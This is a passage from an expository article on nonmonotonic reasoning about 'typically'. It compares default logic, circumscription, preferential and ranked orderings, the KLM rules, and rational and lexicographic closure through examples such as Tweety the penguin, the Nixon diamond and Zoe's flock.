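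Even a sceptical reasoner may not be cautious enough. In Denecker and colleagues' version of the Nixon example, most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, nobody is both a hawk and a dove, and some people are neither. Nixon is a hawk in one extension and a dove in the other, so the sceptical reasoner concludes that he is one or the other. But both rules could be wrong about Nixon, and someone with ties to both groups may be especially likely to be neither a hawk nor a dove. Denecker and colleagues would apply neither rule. In their view, incomplete information calls for one state of belief that leaves several situations open, and an agent with several states of belief does not know what to believe.

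In other examples scepticism makes the reasoner too cautious. Zoe knows that exactly 85 of the 100 birds in her flock fly, but not which ones. The bird rule lets her assume that any 85 of them fly, and the remaining 15 must then be flightless, so there is one extension for each choice of 15. Adopting one of these extensions would mean picking out 15 birds as flightless for no reason. If she instead accepts only what all the extensions share, she can't conclude that any particular bird flies, because each bird is flightless in some extension. Before she learned the number, she would have concluded that every one of them flies.

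This is a version of the *lottery paradox*, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one must win. *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge* (Neufeld and Horton, 2013) notes that many writers have found the paradox in default logics. It seems to be a serious problem for this reading of "typically", since people usually know that there are exceptions they cannot identify.

### Denying a default or deriving a new one

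A default rule is a policy, neither true nor false, so there is no way to deny one in default logic. Someone who denies that birds typically sing can leave out the rule that they do, but this doesn't distinguish her from someone who has never thought about it. Adding the rule that birds typically don't sing would make a stronger claim than she intends, since neither rule is appropriate if half of all birds sing.

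Default logic also cannot derive new defaults from old ones. For example, "birds typically fly or swim" should follow from "birds typically fly". Default logic gives the right result for each bird, since an extension that contains Fly(Tweety) also contains "Tweety flies or swims". But an extension contains only statements about the world, not default rules, so the generalisation does not follow.

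Autoepistemic logic does better in one respect, because its rules are statements. An agent can believe that if his guidebook is reliable, then a certain rule holds, and adopt the rule when he finds that the book is reliable. Negation is still a problem. The negation of the statement about Tweety is:

Bird(Tweety) ∧ ¬L¬Fly(Tweety) ∧ ¬Fly(Tweety)

An agent who believed this would believe both that Tweety doesn't fly and that the agent himself has no such belief. An agent with perfect insight into his own beliefs can't consistently believe both. If we add quantifiers, the negation becomes "some bird does not fly, and I don't believe of it that it doesn't". This is consistent, and Zoe believes it about her flock. But she also believes that birds typically fly, so it can't be the denial of that generalisation.

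### Penguins, Québécois and high-school dropouts

The penguin example worked because "no penguin flies" was a fact. Suppose it is a default instead, perhaps because the reasoner does not want to rule out an odd penguin:

Penguin(x) : ¬Fly(x) / ¬Fly(x)

If Tweety is a penguin and all penguins are birds, there are two extensions, as with Nixon. Tweety flies in one and not in the other. Most people would give the penguin rule priority because penguins are a subclass of birds, but default logic does not.

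Reiter and Criscuolo noticed this problem in their own example. All Québécois are Canadians, Canadians are typically native English speakers, and Québécois typically are not. To remove the unwanted extension, they change the justification of the more general rule:

Canadian(x) : English(x) ∧ ¬Québécois(x) / English(x)

The rule no longer applies to someone known to be Québécois, but it still applies to a Canadian about whom we know nothing else, because assuming that she is not from Quebec is consistent with what we know.

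This works, but it brings back part of the list of exceptions that default rules were meant to avoid. A designer who adds a default may also have to rewrite old ones that were fine on their own. Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a program that would find pairs of rules that might conflict and ask the designer what to conclude in each case. The new rules also aren't normal, so an extension may not exist. Later systems rank defaults by specificity instead, so the designer doesn't have to write these priorities by hand.

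A preference for specific rules would not solve every problem of this kind. High-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Given that John is a dropout, default logic chains the two rules and concludes that he is employed. Reiter and Criscuolo think we should not assume either that he has a job or that he doesn't. No conflicting rule about dropouts exists to take priority, so the designer has to block the chain by changing the rule about adults.

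### Reasoning by cases

Suppose that most Swedes are blond, most Japanese have black hair, and all we know about Boris is that he is either Swedish or Japanese. Denecker and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that his hair is blond or black. Default logic does not give this conclusion, because the prerequisite of one rule is that Boris is Swedish, the prerequisite of the other is that he is Japanese, and the reasoner believes neither. She needs a third rule, with "Swedish or Japanese" as its prerequisite. If she then learns that Boris has black hair and wants to conclude that he is Japanese, she needs a fourth.

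Denecker and colleagues extend this objection to Moore's logic, but whether it applies there depends on how we write the rules. With Konolige's translation, the first rule begins "if I believe that Boris is a Swede", and the inference fails as before. In Moore's own form, the rule begins "if Boris is a Swede". The agent doesn't believe that Boris isn't blond or that his hair isn't black, so the two rules reduce to "if he is a Swede, he is blond" and "if he is Japanese, he has black hair". "Blond or black" then follows by classical logic.

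It is not obvious that reasoning by cases should always be allowed. Neufeld and Horton construct a setting in which we might draw one conclusion from "a or b" and a different one from either a or b alone. They argue that Reiter's original system can represent this difference and that some other approaches can't. The difference could arise if "typically" means "in at least 80% of cases". For example, a firm has 100 employees who speak French and 100 who speak German. Eighty people speak both, and they are the only ones who work abroad. French speakers therefore typically work abroad, and so do German speakers, but only two-thirds of the 120 people who speak at least one of the languages do. This can't happen with Swedes and Japanese, because nobody in the example is both. Failing to reason by cases is therefore a fault in Boris's case, but in the firm's it avoids a false conclusion.

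### What Reiter's rules are good for

Denecker and colleagues trace most of these problems to one step, in which Reiter restated "most birds can fly" as a rule of inference and then formalised the restatement. Moore had criticised other researchers for the same step but did not mention Reiter, so few people applied the criticism to default logic. According to Denecker and colleagues, default logic is a logic of autoepistemic reasoning, and "most A's are B's" supports different inferences. For example, that statement supports a conclusion about Boris but not about Nixon.

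Their description of the target is a little unfair, since Reiter and Criscuolo said explicitly that default logic was not meant for purely statistical uses of "most", and they called defaults rules of inference. But the objection doesn't depend on statistics. "A normal bird flies" isn't about anyone's information either, and it is just as hard to derive the right answers about penguins and Boris from what the reasoner does not know.

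Denecker and colleagues find Reiter's rules correct when a convention makes the absence of information meaningful. Suppose that an airport customs database records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American. The right rule has no prerequisite:

: Nationality(x) = USA / Nationality(x) = USA

If the database has no nationality for a passenger, the passenger is American, provided that the staff have followed the convention of leaving nationality blank only for Americans. It doesn't matter whether most passengers are American. In another example, a department normally meets on Wednesdays at noon, and people can assume that time unless someone announces a different one.

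Brachman and Levesque (2005) list similar defaults in their teaching slides, separately from defaults about what is normal and what is true of most cases. A city's speed limit applies unless a sign shows otherwise, and a person who mentions a petrol station two blocks away implies that it is open. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, also distinguishes between inferences based on frequency, on typicality and on one's own lack of information. He warns that the last kind is reliable only when the reasoner would probably have heard if the conclusion were false. Someone who has never heard whether Mark Twain had children (he did) shouldn't conclude that he had none, because many people have children and it is easy not to know about a particular writer's.

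The same condition explains why the customs rule is safer than the bird rule. Customs staff can make their rule reliable by recording every foreign passenger, but nobody keeps a record of every bird that can't fly.

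## Typically as what holds in the most normal cases

Default logic bases its conclusion about Tweety on what the reasoner does not know, while the normality reading of "typically" bases it on what birds are like when nothing unusual is going on. The normality reading grew out of John McCarthy's *circumscription*, another of the systems in the 1980 issue of *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Keeping abnormality to a minimum

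The usual way to state a generalisation in circumscription is to add a condition to a universal statement:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Fly(x))

In words, every bird that is not abnormal flies. Ab covers whatever might stop a bird from flying, so we don't have to list exceptions such as broken wings and oil spills. We can't yet conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety may be abnormal. Circumscription therefore restricts us to the situations in which the set of abnormal things is as small as the facts allow.

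If we know only that Tweety is a bird, three kinds of situation fit the facts:

- Tweety is not abnormal and flies.
- Tweety is abnormal and flies anyway.
- Tweety is abnormal and does not fly.

Nothing has to be abnormal, so we keep only the situation in which Tweety is not abnormal, and conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the only situation left is one in which Tweety is abnormal and does not fly, so we withdraw the conclusion.

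The designer has to say which properties may differ between the situations we compare. If we compare only situations in which the same individuals fly, a situation where Tweety doesn't fly has no alternative with fewer abnormalities, so we can't conclude whether Tweety flies. One set of abnormal individuals counts as smaller than another only if it is part of the other. Each choice of 15 abnormal birds in Zoe's flock is therefore minimal, so circumscription doesn't solve the lottery paradox.

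Conflicting generalisations cause the same problem as in default logic. Suppose we add that penguins normally don't fly, using a second predicate, Ab<sub>2</sub>, for abnormal penguins. If Tweety is a penguin, it must be either an abnormal bird or an abnormal penguin, and minimising abnormality doesn't favour either. The designer can give one kind of abnormality priority, but *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* points out that there is no standard way to choose the priorities.

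Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor also find that circumscription cannot distinguish between two claims. "Penguins normally fly" is false, but "Normally, if a bird is a penguin, it flies" is acceptable, if a little odd, because normal birds fly and so satisfy the conditional. In circumscription, the claims would be Penguin ∧ ¬Ab → Fly and ¬Ab → (Penguin → Fly), which are logically equivalent.

### An ordering of situations

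Circumscription prefers one situation to another if it contains fewer abnormalities. Yoav Shoham generalised this by allowing any ordering of situations from more to less normal. The truth condition is then:

A ⇒ B is true if and only if B holds in every most normal A-situation.

An A-situation is a situation in which A is true. An A-situation is most normal if no other A-situation is more normal. We can read A ⇒ B as "if A, normally B".

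Booth, Casini and colleagues (2019), in *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic*, give an ordering for birds, flight and penguins, which we can take to describe a single animal:

| Rank | Situations |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | a flying bird that is not a penguin; a flying animal that is not a bird; a flightless animal that is not a bird |
| 1 | a flightless bird that is not a penguin; a flightless penguin |
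| 2 | a flying penguin |

The most normal bird is at rank 0 and flies, so Bird ⇒ Fly is true. The most normal penguin is at rank 1 and doesn't fly, so Penguin ⇒ ¬Fly is also true. The two generalisations don't conflict, because the restrictor determines which situations we compare.

This also explains why "normally" needs two arguments. In *Normality Logic*, McCarthy (1986) drafted a logic with a one-place operator N, where Np means "normally p". Kraus and colleagues argue that no such operator is expressive enough. There are no penguins at rank 0, so N(Penguin → Fly) and N(Penguin → ¬Fly) would both be true. Putting N after the arrow, as in Penguin → N(¬Fly), doesn't help either, because N refers to the most normal situations of all, where some animals fly.

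The truth condition assumes that there are most normal A-situations. If there were a more normal situation for every bird situation, none would be most normal, and "birds normally fly" and "birds normally don't fly" would both be true because there would be no counterexample. Kraus and colleagues exclude this with *smoothness*, which requires every A-situation to be either most normal or less normal than one that is. Any finite set of situations satisfies this condition.

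### Six rules and the orderings that satisfy them

Kraus and colleagues ask which generalisations a reasoner should accept, given those she already accepts. Their main system, called P, has six rules:

- *Reflexivity*: A ⇒ A. Birds are normally birds.
- *Left logical equivalence*: if A and B are true in exactly the same situations and A ⇒ C, then B ⇒ C. If hens normally lay eggs, so do female chickens.
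- *Right weakening*: if A ⇒ B and B implies C in every situation, then A ⇒ C. If birds normally fly, they normally fly or swim.
- *And*: if A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ B ∧ C. If birds normally fly and normally build nests, they normally do both.
- *Or*: if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then A ∨ B ⇒ C. If ducks normally swim and penguins normally swim, an animal that is a duck or a penguin normally swims.
- *Cautious monotonicity*: if A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ∧ B ⇒ C. If birds normally build nests and normally fly, nest-building birds normally fly.

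Right weakening lets us derive "birds normally fly or swim" from "birds normally fly", which default logic could not do. Together with the Or rule, it also lets us correctly conclude that Boris, who is either Swedish or Japanese, normally has blond or black hair. The And rule fails if "typically" means "in at least 80% of cases", because in a flock of 100 birds, 85 may fly and 85 may build nests while only 70 do both. Ernest Adams's probabilistic semantics, which uses proportions arbitrarily close to 100%, satisfies all six rules.

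Cautious monotonicity is the principle that learning something we expected shouldn't make us give up a conclusion. David Makinson showed that default logic sometimes violates it, even when every default rule is normal. A related principle, *Cut*, follows from the six rules. For example, if birds normally build nests, and nest-building birds normally fly, then birds normally fly. Together, the two principles imply that learning something we expected changes none of our conclusions.

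The Or rule fails if A ⇒ B is given one epistemic reading, "if all I know is A, it is sensible to suppose B". Suppose all I know about a bird is that it has an odd number of feathers. Somebody must have counted them, so it is sensible to suppose that the bird is in a laboratory. The same goes for an even number. But if all I know is that the number is odd or even, I have no reason to suppose this. Kraus and colleagues reply that this reading contains an implicit knowledge operator. My knowing that the number is odd implies that the bird is in a laboratory, and Or does not let us combine "I know that it is odd" and "I know that it is even" into "I know that it is odd or even".

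The system leaves out some familiar rules of classical logic. One is *contraposition*, which would take us from "birds are normally not penguins" to "penguins are normally not birds". Another is *transitivity*, which would take us from "dropouts are normally adults" and "adults are normally employed" to "dropouts are normally employed". The six rules don't imply that conclusion, so the designer doesn't have to block it by hand.

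The rules can still produce generalisations that nobody wrote down. Suppose the knowledge base says that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally don't fly and that birds normally fly. Then:

1. By cautious monotonicity, birds that are penguins normally don't fly.
2. By right weakening, birds that are penguins normally satisfy "is not a penguin or does not fly". Birds that aren't penguins always satisfy it, so by Or, birds in general normally satisfy it.
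3. Birds also normally fly. By And and right weakening, birds are normally not penguins.

In the Nixon example, the rules imply that people are normally not both Quakers and Republicans. They don't imply that people who are both are normally pacifists, or that they normally aren't. Kraus and colleagues would rather leave it undecided whether such people are normally pacifists than choose between extensions.

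Kraus and colleagues prove that six rules are enough. Their *representation theorem* is that a set of generalisations obeys all six rules if and only if some smooth ordering makes exactly those generalisations true. It is fairly easy to show that the generalisations made true by a smooth ordering obey the rules. For Or, any most normal situation with a duck or a penguin is also a most normal duck situation or a most normal penguin situation, so the animal swims. Proving the other direction requires building an ordering from the generalisations. The same situation sometimes has to appear at several places in that ordering, which Shoham's version did not allow.

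The theorem implies that a generalisation follows from others by the six rules if and only if it is true in every ordering that makes the others true. We can therefore show that a generalisation does not follow by finding one ordering in which the others are true and it is false. In *The KLM Representation Theorem for System C, Formally*, Walther, Sauerwald and Heyninck used the proof assistant Rocq to check the corresponding theorem for a weaker system. Neither theorem shows that English speakers follow these rules when they use "typically".

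### Rational monotonicity

The six rules still don't take us from "birds normally fly" to "white birds normally fly". Cautious monotonicity doesn't apply, because birds are not normally white. Kraus and colleagues propose a stronger principle, *rational monotonicity*:

If A ⇒ C is true and A ⇒ ¬B is not, then A ∧ B ⇒ C.

Birds normally fly. If it is not the case that birds are normally non-white, then white birds normally fly too. The principle doesn't let us conclude that penguins normally fly, because birds are normally not penguins. In general, we withdraw a conclusion only when we learn something we expected to be false. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, regard this as the principle's most attractive feature.

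Kraus and colleagues show that circumscription can violate even a weaker principle. In their example, adapted here to Tweety, we assume that Tweety is normal and compare only situations that agree about Tweety's colour. Suppose we learn that Tweety is abnormal if and only if Tweety is white. There are now two minimal situations, one with a white, abnormal Tweety and one with a normal Tweety of another colour, so we no longer conclude that Tweety is normal. We would also lose the conclusion if we learned that Tweety is abnormal if and only if Tweety is *not* white. One of these two statements must be true, yet learning either one makes us drop the conclusion. Letting colour vary in the comparison would avoid the problem here.

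Rational monotonicity may not always be reasonable. Makinson found an ordering of three situations that satisfies the six rules but not this one. To illustrate this, suppose that the only bird in Zoe's yard is a hen, a duck or a penguin. She knows from a local survey of water birds that a duck is more normal than a penguin, but she cannot compare a hen with either. In the most normal situations the bird is a hen or a duck, so she concludes that it is not a penguin. She has not concluded that it is a duck, so if she then learns that it isn't one, rational monotonicity requires her to keep her conclusion that it is not a penguin. But she has no grounds for ranking a hen above a penguin.

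Lehmann and Magidor prove that rational monotonicity holds exactly when we can rank all situations by how normal they are, allowing ties. With such a ranking, a hen that is no less normal than a duck must be more normal than a penguin. The philosopher John Pollock had objected to a similar principle for "if it were" conditionals. Lehmann and Magidor reply that such objections don't apply to their conditionals, whose truth doesn't depend on the actual world. The reply does not seem to help Zoe, whose problem is a missing comparison. She could treat the hen and the duck as tied, but that would be a further assumption.

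Ranks alone don't determine whether white birds normally fly. Some rankings that make "birds normally fly" true also make white birds exceptional and flightless. These rankings don't violate the principle, because in them birds are normally not white. Lehmann and Magidor prove that any generalisation true in every ranking that fits a set of generalisations is also true in every ordering that fits them. To conclude that white birds fly, a reasoner has to prefer some rankings to others, as in Lehmann and Magidor's *rational closure*, which treats as little as possible as exceptional.

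### Defining "normally" with ordinary modal operators

Boutilier (1991), in *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance*, defines the normality conditional with the kind of operators that logicians use for necessity and possibility. □φ is true in a situation if φ holds in every situation at least as normal as that one, including the situation itself. □<sup>↔</sup>φ means that φ holds in every situation, whatever its rank, and ◇<sup>↔</sup>φ means that φ holds in at least one. The definition is:

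A ⇒ B = □<sup>↔</sup>¬A ∨ ◇<sup>↔</sup>(A ∧ □(A → B))

The formula means that either A is never true, or B holds in some A-situation and in every A-situation at least as normal as that one. The ordinary conditional inside the formula causes no problems because □ is a kind of "always", and that conditional works well with "always".

Take three situations, from most to least normal:

1. Tweety is a bird, is not a penguin and flies.
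2. Tweety is a bird and a penguin and does not fly.
3. Tweety is a bird and a penguin and flies.

Bird ⇒ Fly is true because Tweety is a bird and flies in situation 1, and no other situation is at least as normal.

Penguin ⇒ ¬Fly is true because Tweety is a flightless penguin in situation 2 and is not a penguin in situation 1, the only more normal situation.

For Penguin ⇒ Fly to be true, there must be a penguin situation such that the penguin flies in it and in every penguin situation at least as normal. Situation 2 doesn't qualify because its penguin doesn't fly, and situation 3 doesn't qualify because situation 2 is more normal. So Penguin ⇒ Fly is false.

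An earlier definition by Boutilier covered only situations at least as normal as the one in which someone makes the claim. "Penguins normally fly" would then be true in situation 1, because no situation at least that normal contains a penguin. Boutilier later rejected this definition because exceptional situations should also help determine what is normal. The new definition also does not require smoothness. In an endless series of ever more normal bird situations, birds normally fly if they fly in every situation from some point on.

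Kraus and colleagues treat A ⇒ B as a relation between two statements, so one can't negate it or put it inside a longer formula. Boutilier treats it as a statement, which allows both. His *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs* uses this to describe a door that is neither normally open nor normally closed. Someone can likewise deny that birds normally sing without claiming that they normally don't, which was impossible with default rules.

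### Three other ways to add "typically" to a language

Other logics attach normality to a smaller part of the sentence:

- *Defeasible necessity*, from Britz and Varzinczak (2013), in *Defeasible Modalities*, is a weaker version of an existing modal operator. If □φ means that φ holds in every accessible situation, then □<sup>~</sup>φ means that φ holds in the most normal of the accessible situations.
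- *The typicality operator*, •, belongs to Propositional Typicality Logic. •A is true in a situation if A is true there and no A-situation is more normal, so "birds typically fly" becomes •Bird → Fly.
- *T(C)* belongs to typicality versions of description logics, a family of languages for classifying things. Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about Typicality and Probabilities in Preferential Description Logics*, write "birds typically fly" as T(Bird) ⊑ Fly, which means that the most typical birds are all among the things that fly.

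Defeasible necessity is useful when the speaker's own situation may be abnormal. Britz and Varzinczak discuss a ten-year minimum sentence for rhino poaching. A law under which poaching ought to carry this sentence *in normal situations* has no force when the present situation is abnormal. The law still applies if it is reworded so that, in any situation, poaching *normally ought to* carry this sentence, because it then concerns the most normal of the situations that the law permits.

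The typicality operator • can appear anywhere in a formula, so it can express everything A ⇒ B can and more. Booth and colleagues write "ostriches are not typical birds" as Ostrich → ¬•Bird. On its own, •p means that every possible situation is a most normal p-situation, and they prove that no set of ordinary normality conditionals is equivalent to it.

T(C) differs from the other two because it ranks individuals. A model can contain two birds, Tweety and Polly, with Tweety more typical than Polly. This suits a database of individuals, but it changes what the generalisation means. If a storm grounds every bird, the most typical of the actual birds doesn't fly, so T(Bird) ⊑ Fly is false. With an ordering of situations, "birds normally fly" would still be true. Giordano and colleagues can get a similar result with models that contain an individual for every combination of properties consistent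 with the knowledge base.

There is also only one ranking of individuals. If Paola is a more typical worker than Fabrizio, and both play chess, she must also be a more typical chess player. This seems wrong, since someone can be an odd worker but an ordinary chess player.

None of these operators makes the logic nonmonotonic by itself. In an example from Giordano and colleagues, workers are typically reachable at the office, but "smart workers", who often work at home, typically are not. If we know only that Paola is a smart worker, we can't deduce that she is not at the office, because she may not be a typical smart worker. Giordano and colleagues therefore prefer models in which individuals are as typical as the knowledge base allows, an idea they compare to circumscription.

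### Knowing what is normal and normally knowing

Defeasible necessity can also apply to knowledge, where the accessible situations are those compatible with what an agent knows. In *Defeasible Modes of Inference*, Britz and Varzinczak read the resulting operator as "the agent knows that normally φ" and distinguish it from "normally, the agent knows that φ".

Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. She knows that there is a hen but can't rule out a silent dog. Suppose that yards without dogs are more normal. The most normal situation compatible with her information has a hen and no dog, so "Zoe knows that normally there is no dog" is true on this definition. But "Normally, Zoe knows that there is no dog" is false, because even in the most normal situations she can't tell a yard without a dog from one with a silent dog.

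The truth values can also be reversed. Suppose Zoe can normally see the yard and so knows there is no dog in it, but today a dog is licking her hand. Then "normally, Zoe knows that there is no dog" is true. The other statement is false, because every situation compatible with what she knows today contains a dog.

Unlike K, this operator doesn't guarantee truth. In the original example, it gives the same result even if there is a silent dog in the yard. Britz and Varzinczak call it "defeasible knowledge" and have in mind cases like the speed of light, which we know to be the highest possible speed even though we can imagine a faster particle. But "knows that normally" seems a slightly misleading translation, because the definition doesn't require Zoe to know which yards are more normal, or to have any view about it. "Normally, given what Zoe knows, there is no dog" would be closer.

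Whether the same formula is epistemic also depends on what the ordering ranks. In *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs*, Boutilier ranks situations by how readily an agent would accept them. The agent believes φ if φ holds in some situation and in every situation at least as plausible as it. A ⇒ B means that either A is impossible or the agent finds "A and B" more plausible than "A and not B", so "birds typically fly" describes the agent's expectations. The sentence is about birds themselves if the ordering instead ranks situations by how normal they are, regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

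### Where the ordering comes from

All these definitions assume the ordering. They refer to the most normal bird situations but give no way to recognise them. If we can recognise them only by the fact that birds fly in them, the definitions are circular. Circumscription has the same problem with "abnormal".

Kraus and colleagues can reply that the rules are their main object of study and that the ordering is a technical tool, which they never meant as a justification for the rules. Their proof shows how to recover an ordering from the generalisations a person accepts. For example, if she thinks that an animal that is either a robin or a penguin is normally a robin, then robins are at least as ordinary for her as penguins. This makes the ordering less mysterious, but it doesn't explain what would make her generalisations true.

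Another answer is to identify the ordering with something more familiar. Lehmann and Magidor place it in the agent's mind, much as Boutilier does with plausibility. But if the ordering consists of expectations, Delgrande's argument about vanishing believers applies, because birds would still normally fly if nobody expected anything. Britz and Varzinczak instead make the ordering part of the background description of the world. This avoids Delgrande's argument but does not explain what makes one situation more normal than another.

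People already make such comparisons, so one might also say that no explanation is needed. Nearly everyone would agree that it is more normal for a hen to have two legs than one. It is harder to compare whole situations, such as a one-legged hen in fine weather and a two-legged hen in a hurricane. Rational monotonicity requires an answer for every such pair, even if the answer is that they are tied.

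A designer can let the generalisations determine the ordering, as Giordano and colleagues do when they make individuals as typical as the knowledge base allows. Nobody then has to decide about hens and hurricanes, which is probably enough for a program that only draws conclusions. This approach doesn't help someone who wants to know whether birds normally fly, because the designer has already put that generalisation into the knowledge base.

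## Deciding what follows from a set of typical generalisations

If all we know is that birds normally fly, neither Kraus and colleagues' six rules nor rational monotonicity settles whether green birds normally do. Lehmann and Magidor find this gap particularly annoying, because someone with no information about whether colour affects flight would sensibly assume that it doesn't. A designer could add a default for green birds, but would then need others for small birds, hungry birds and birds with any other irrelevant property.

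### Ranking the defaults

*Rational closure* fills the gap with a ranking that a program can compute from the defaults alone. Read each default A ⇒ B as the ordinary conditional A → B. A restrictor is *exceptional* for a set of defaults if these conditionals together imply that nothing satisfies it. The procedure is:

1. Start with all the defaults.
2. Give rank 0 to those whose restrictors are not exceptional, and remove them.
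3. Repeat with the remaining defaults, which gives ranks 1, 2 and so on.
4. Stop when no defaults are left, or when all the remaining restrictors are exceptional. Any defaults left over have no rank, and their restrictors describe impossible cases.

Take four defaults:

- Bird ⇒ Fly
- Bird ⇒ Wings
- Penguin ⇒ Bird
- Penguin ⇒ ¬Fly

A winged, flying bird that is not a penguin satisfies all four defaults, so "bird" is not exceptional. A penguin would have to fly, because it is a bird, and also not fly, so "penguin" is exceptional. In the second round only the two penguin defaults remain. A flightless bird that is a penguin satisfies both, so "penguin" is no longer exceptional. The two defaults about birds therefore have rank 0, and the two about penguins have rank 1.

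To find out whether A ⇒ B follows, we drop defaults one rank at a time, lowest first, until A is no longer exceptional for the rest. A ⇒ B follows if A and the remaining defaults imply B.

- *Do green birds fly?* A green bird can satisfy all four conditionals, so we drop nothing. Bird → Fly is still there, and we conclude that green birds normally fly.
- *Do penguins fly?* "Penguin" is exceptional until we drop the rank 0 defaults. The other two imply that a penguin is a bird and does not fly. Black penguins don't fly either, by the same calculation.

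This is how rational closure implements *specificity*, the principle that a default about a subclass overrides a conflicting default about the larger class. The ranking depends only on which defaults conflict, so nobody has to rewrite the bird rule or tell the program which rule should win, as people had to in default logic.

Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, produces the same results. It also ranks situations. A situation has rank 0 if it violates no default, and otherwise its rank is one more than the highest rank among the defaults it violates. For a single animal, the ranking is:

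| Rank | Situations |
|---|---|
| 0 | a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin; an animal that is neither a bird nor a penguin |
| 1 | a bird that is not a penguin and lacks wings, flight or both; a flightless penguin that is a bird, with or without wings |
| 2 | a penguin that flies; a penguin that is not a bird |

Every situation is as normal as the defaults allow. We can read further conclusions off the table, such as that animals that don't fly are normally not birds, because the most normal flightless animals are all at rank 0. But a flightless bird may or may not be a penguin, since penguins that don't fly and other flightless birds are both at rank 1. Rational closure also leaves open whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist.

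Lehmann and Magidor's procedure takes fairly little computation. With *n* defaults, it needs at most about *n*² checks of whether some ordinary statements are consistent. These checks can be slow in the worst case, but they are fast if every conditional is a *Horn* formula, which roughly means that its if-part is a list of conditions joined by "and" and its then-part is a single property or a denial of one. All four conditionals above have this form. Giordano and colleagues report a version for a standard description logic, in which adding typicality leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

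### What exceptional cases lose

We can't conclude whether penguins have wings. To stop "penguin" from being exceptional, we had to drop all of rank 0, which included "birds have wings" as well as "birds fly", and the remaining defaults don't mention wings. In the table, penguins with and without wings are both at rank 1. The same happens with a robin that we know can't fly. An exceptional class or individual loses every default of the larger class at that rank, including those unrelated to the exception. Pearl called this the blocking of property inheritance.

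A class can lose defaults even when it is exceptional only in a trivial way. If the designer adds a fifth default, that birds are typically not green, then "green bird" becomes exceptional, so we drop rank 0 and can no longer conclude that green birds fly. Rational closure was supposed to let us ignore colour, but it stops doing so once somebody records that the colour is unusual.

Lehmann and Magidor defend this caution. Suppose that most Swedes are blond and tall, and that Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure gives us no reason to expect him to be blond. They argue that this is the only sensible policy when a knowledge base contains only positive defaults. If most short Swedes are blond, or most are dark, the designer can add that. But suppose the program assumed that short Swedes were blond, when only half of them were. The designer could not remove the assumption by adding that short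 Swedes are typically not blond, because that would also be false.

Rational closure also makes assumptions, for example about green birds, but this weakens the argument less than it may seem to. If green birds did not normally fly, rational monotonicity would imply that birds are normally not green, and adding this true default would remove the assumption. High-school dropouts are a more realistic case. From "dropouts are typically adults" and "adults are typically employed", rational closure gives the unwanted conclusion that dropouts are typically employed, which the six rules alone did not. If the designer adds that adults are typically not dropouts, "dropout" becomes exceptional and the conclusion no longer follows. Dropouts are still typically adults, because that default has moved up to rank 1.

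Still, this shows only that caution is convenient for the designer. Learning that penguins can't fly is no reason to doubt that they have wings, and a cautious program would need a separate default for every ordinary feature of every unusual bird.

### Keeping as many defaults as possible

Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, adds a *presumption of independence*, which says that a class that is atypical in one respect should count as typical in others unless there is reason to think otherwise. His *lexicographic closure* implements this by dropping individual defaults instead of whole ranks. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues independently proposed the same construction.

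To find what follows from A, we look at the sets of defaults whose conditionals are jointly consistent with A. As *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes, we compare these sets by counting the defaults they contain at each rank. The best set has the most defaults at the highest rank, and we break ties by counting at the next rank down. If several sets are equally good, we accept only what follows from every one of them.

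For penguins, we can keep both defaults at rank 1. At rank 0, we must drop "birds fly" but can keep "birds have wings". This gives a single best set, which implies that penguins have wings. We can also conclude again that green birds fly, even if birds are typically not green. A wingless penguin now counts as less normal than a winged one because it violates two defaults about birds instead of one. The results still obey the six rules and rational monotonicity.

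Lexicographic closure takes more computation than rational closure. Thirty defaults at one rank have over a billion subsets. A program doesn't have to try them all, but finding the largest consistent subset is hard even when every conditional is a Horn formula, the case where rational closure is fast. Lehmann reports that lexicographic closure is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard in general. It needs at most a polynomial number of consistency checks, but these can be hard.

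Counting defaults also makes the result depend on how the designer writes them down. Suppose we replace the two bird defaults with a single one:

Bird ⇒ Fly ∧ Wings

Under the six rules this single default is equivalent to the original pair, and rational closure gives the same results for both. But a penguin now violates the only default about birds, so lexicographic closure no longer implies that penguins have wings. The designer can use this difference to handle Jon's case. Under lexicographic closure, "Swedes are typically blond" and "Swedes are typically tall" together imply that short Swedes are typically blond, while "Swedes are typically blond and tall" does not. The distinction is useful because the single default suggests that the two features go together, but a designer who doesn't know about it could easily make it by accident.

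Lehmann thinks the two closures correspond to different readings of a default. Rational closure formalises the *prototypical* reading, on which "birds fly" means that typical birds fly and implies nothing about a bird we know to be atypical. On the *presumptive* reading, we presume that a bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary, and evidence that it doesn't fly doesn't affect our presumption that it has wings. Lehmann believes Reiter intended the presumptive reading, and offers lexicographic closure as a better logic for it.

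Neither closure gives a sensible answer for the flock of 100 birds. Suppose Zoe has a separate default for each bird, that it typically flies, and then learns that at least one doesn't. All 100 defaults have rank 0, so under rational closure she drops them all and has no expectations about any bird. Under lexicographic closure she can keep any 99 of them, so she concludes that *exactly* one bird doesn't fly, although she can't tell which. She should expect most of the birds to fly without settling on a number, and this seems to require information about proportions.

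### Following paths and ranking rules by hand

*Inheritance networks*, an older and simpler approach, are diagrams in which arrows between classes mean "are typically" or "are typically not". A program draws conclusions by following the arrows. One path leads from penguins to birds to wings, and nothing opposes it, so the program concludes that penguins have wings. Another path leads from penguins to birds to flight, but a negative arrow runs directly from penguins to flight.

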